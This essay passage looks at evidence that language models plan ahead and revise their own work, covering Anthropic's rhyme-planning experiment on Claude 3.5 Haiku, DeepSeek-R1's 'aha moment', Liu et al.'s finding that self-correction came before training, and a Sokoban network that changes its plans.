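Researchers have found at least one case of a language model preparing for something it had yet to write. In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its internal activity represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. It then ended the line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", it wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

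The edit shows that the model represented the ending in advance and that this representation shaped the words before it. It is less clear what would count as M. Ending on "rabbit" is the rhyme itself rather than an earlier step that causes it. The words in the middle of the line are better candidates, since they prepare for "rabbit" and would be odd without it. But the evidence concerns the model's representation of the ending. Further work would have to show that the model also represented those middle words in advance, as a way of getting there.

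In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a language model began to go back over its own work while being trained with rewards for correct answers. In one example, it stopped in the middle of an equation, wrote that it was having an "aha moment", and started again from an earlier step. Bush and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, the model that came out of this work, as a parallel to the way their Sokoban network revises its plans.

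"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" (Liu et al., 2025) found that the model DeepSeek started from already wrote passages in which it said "wait" and corrected itself, before the training that was supposed to have produced them. The model had learned from a large amount of human writing, in which people often do the same. The training may well have made such passages more frequent or more useful, but the phrase alone is not a sign of a new ability.

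A written exclamation also isn't good evidence of the experience that psychologists study in people. The Sokoban network is a more convincing example of a system revising its plan. When a wall blocks its planned route, the activity along that route drops and another route replaces it. Researchers can observe this change even though the network doesn't use words.
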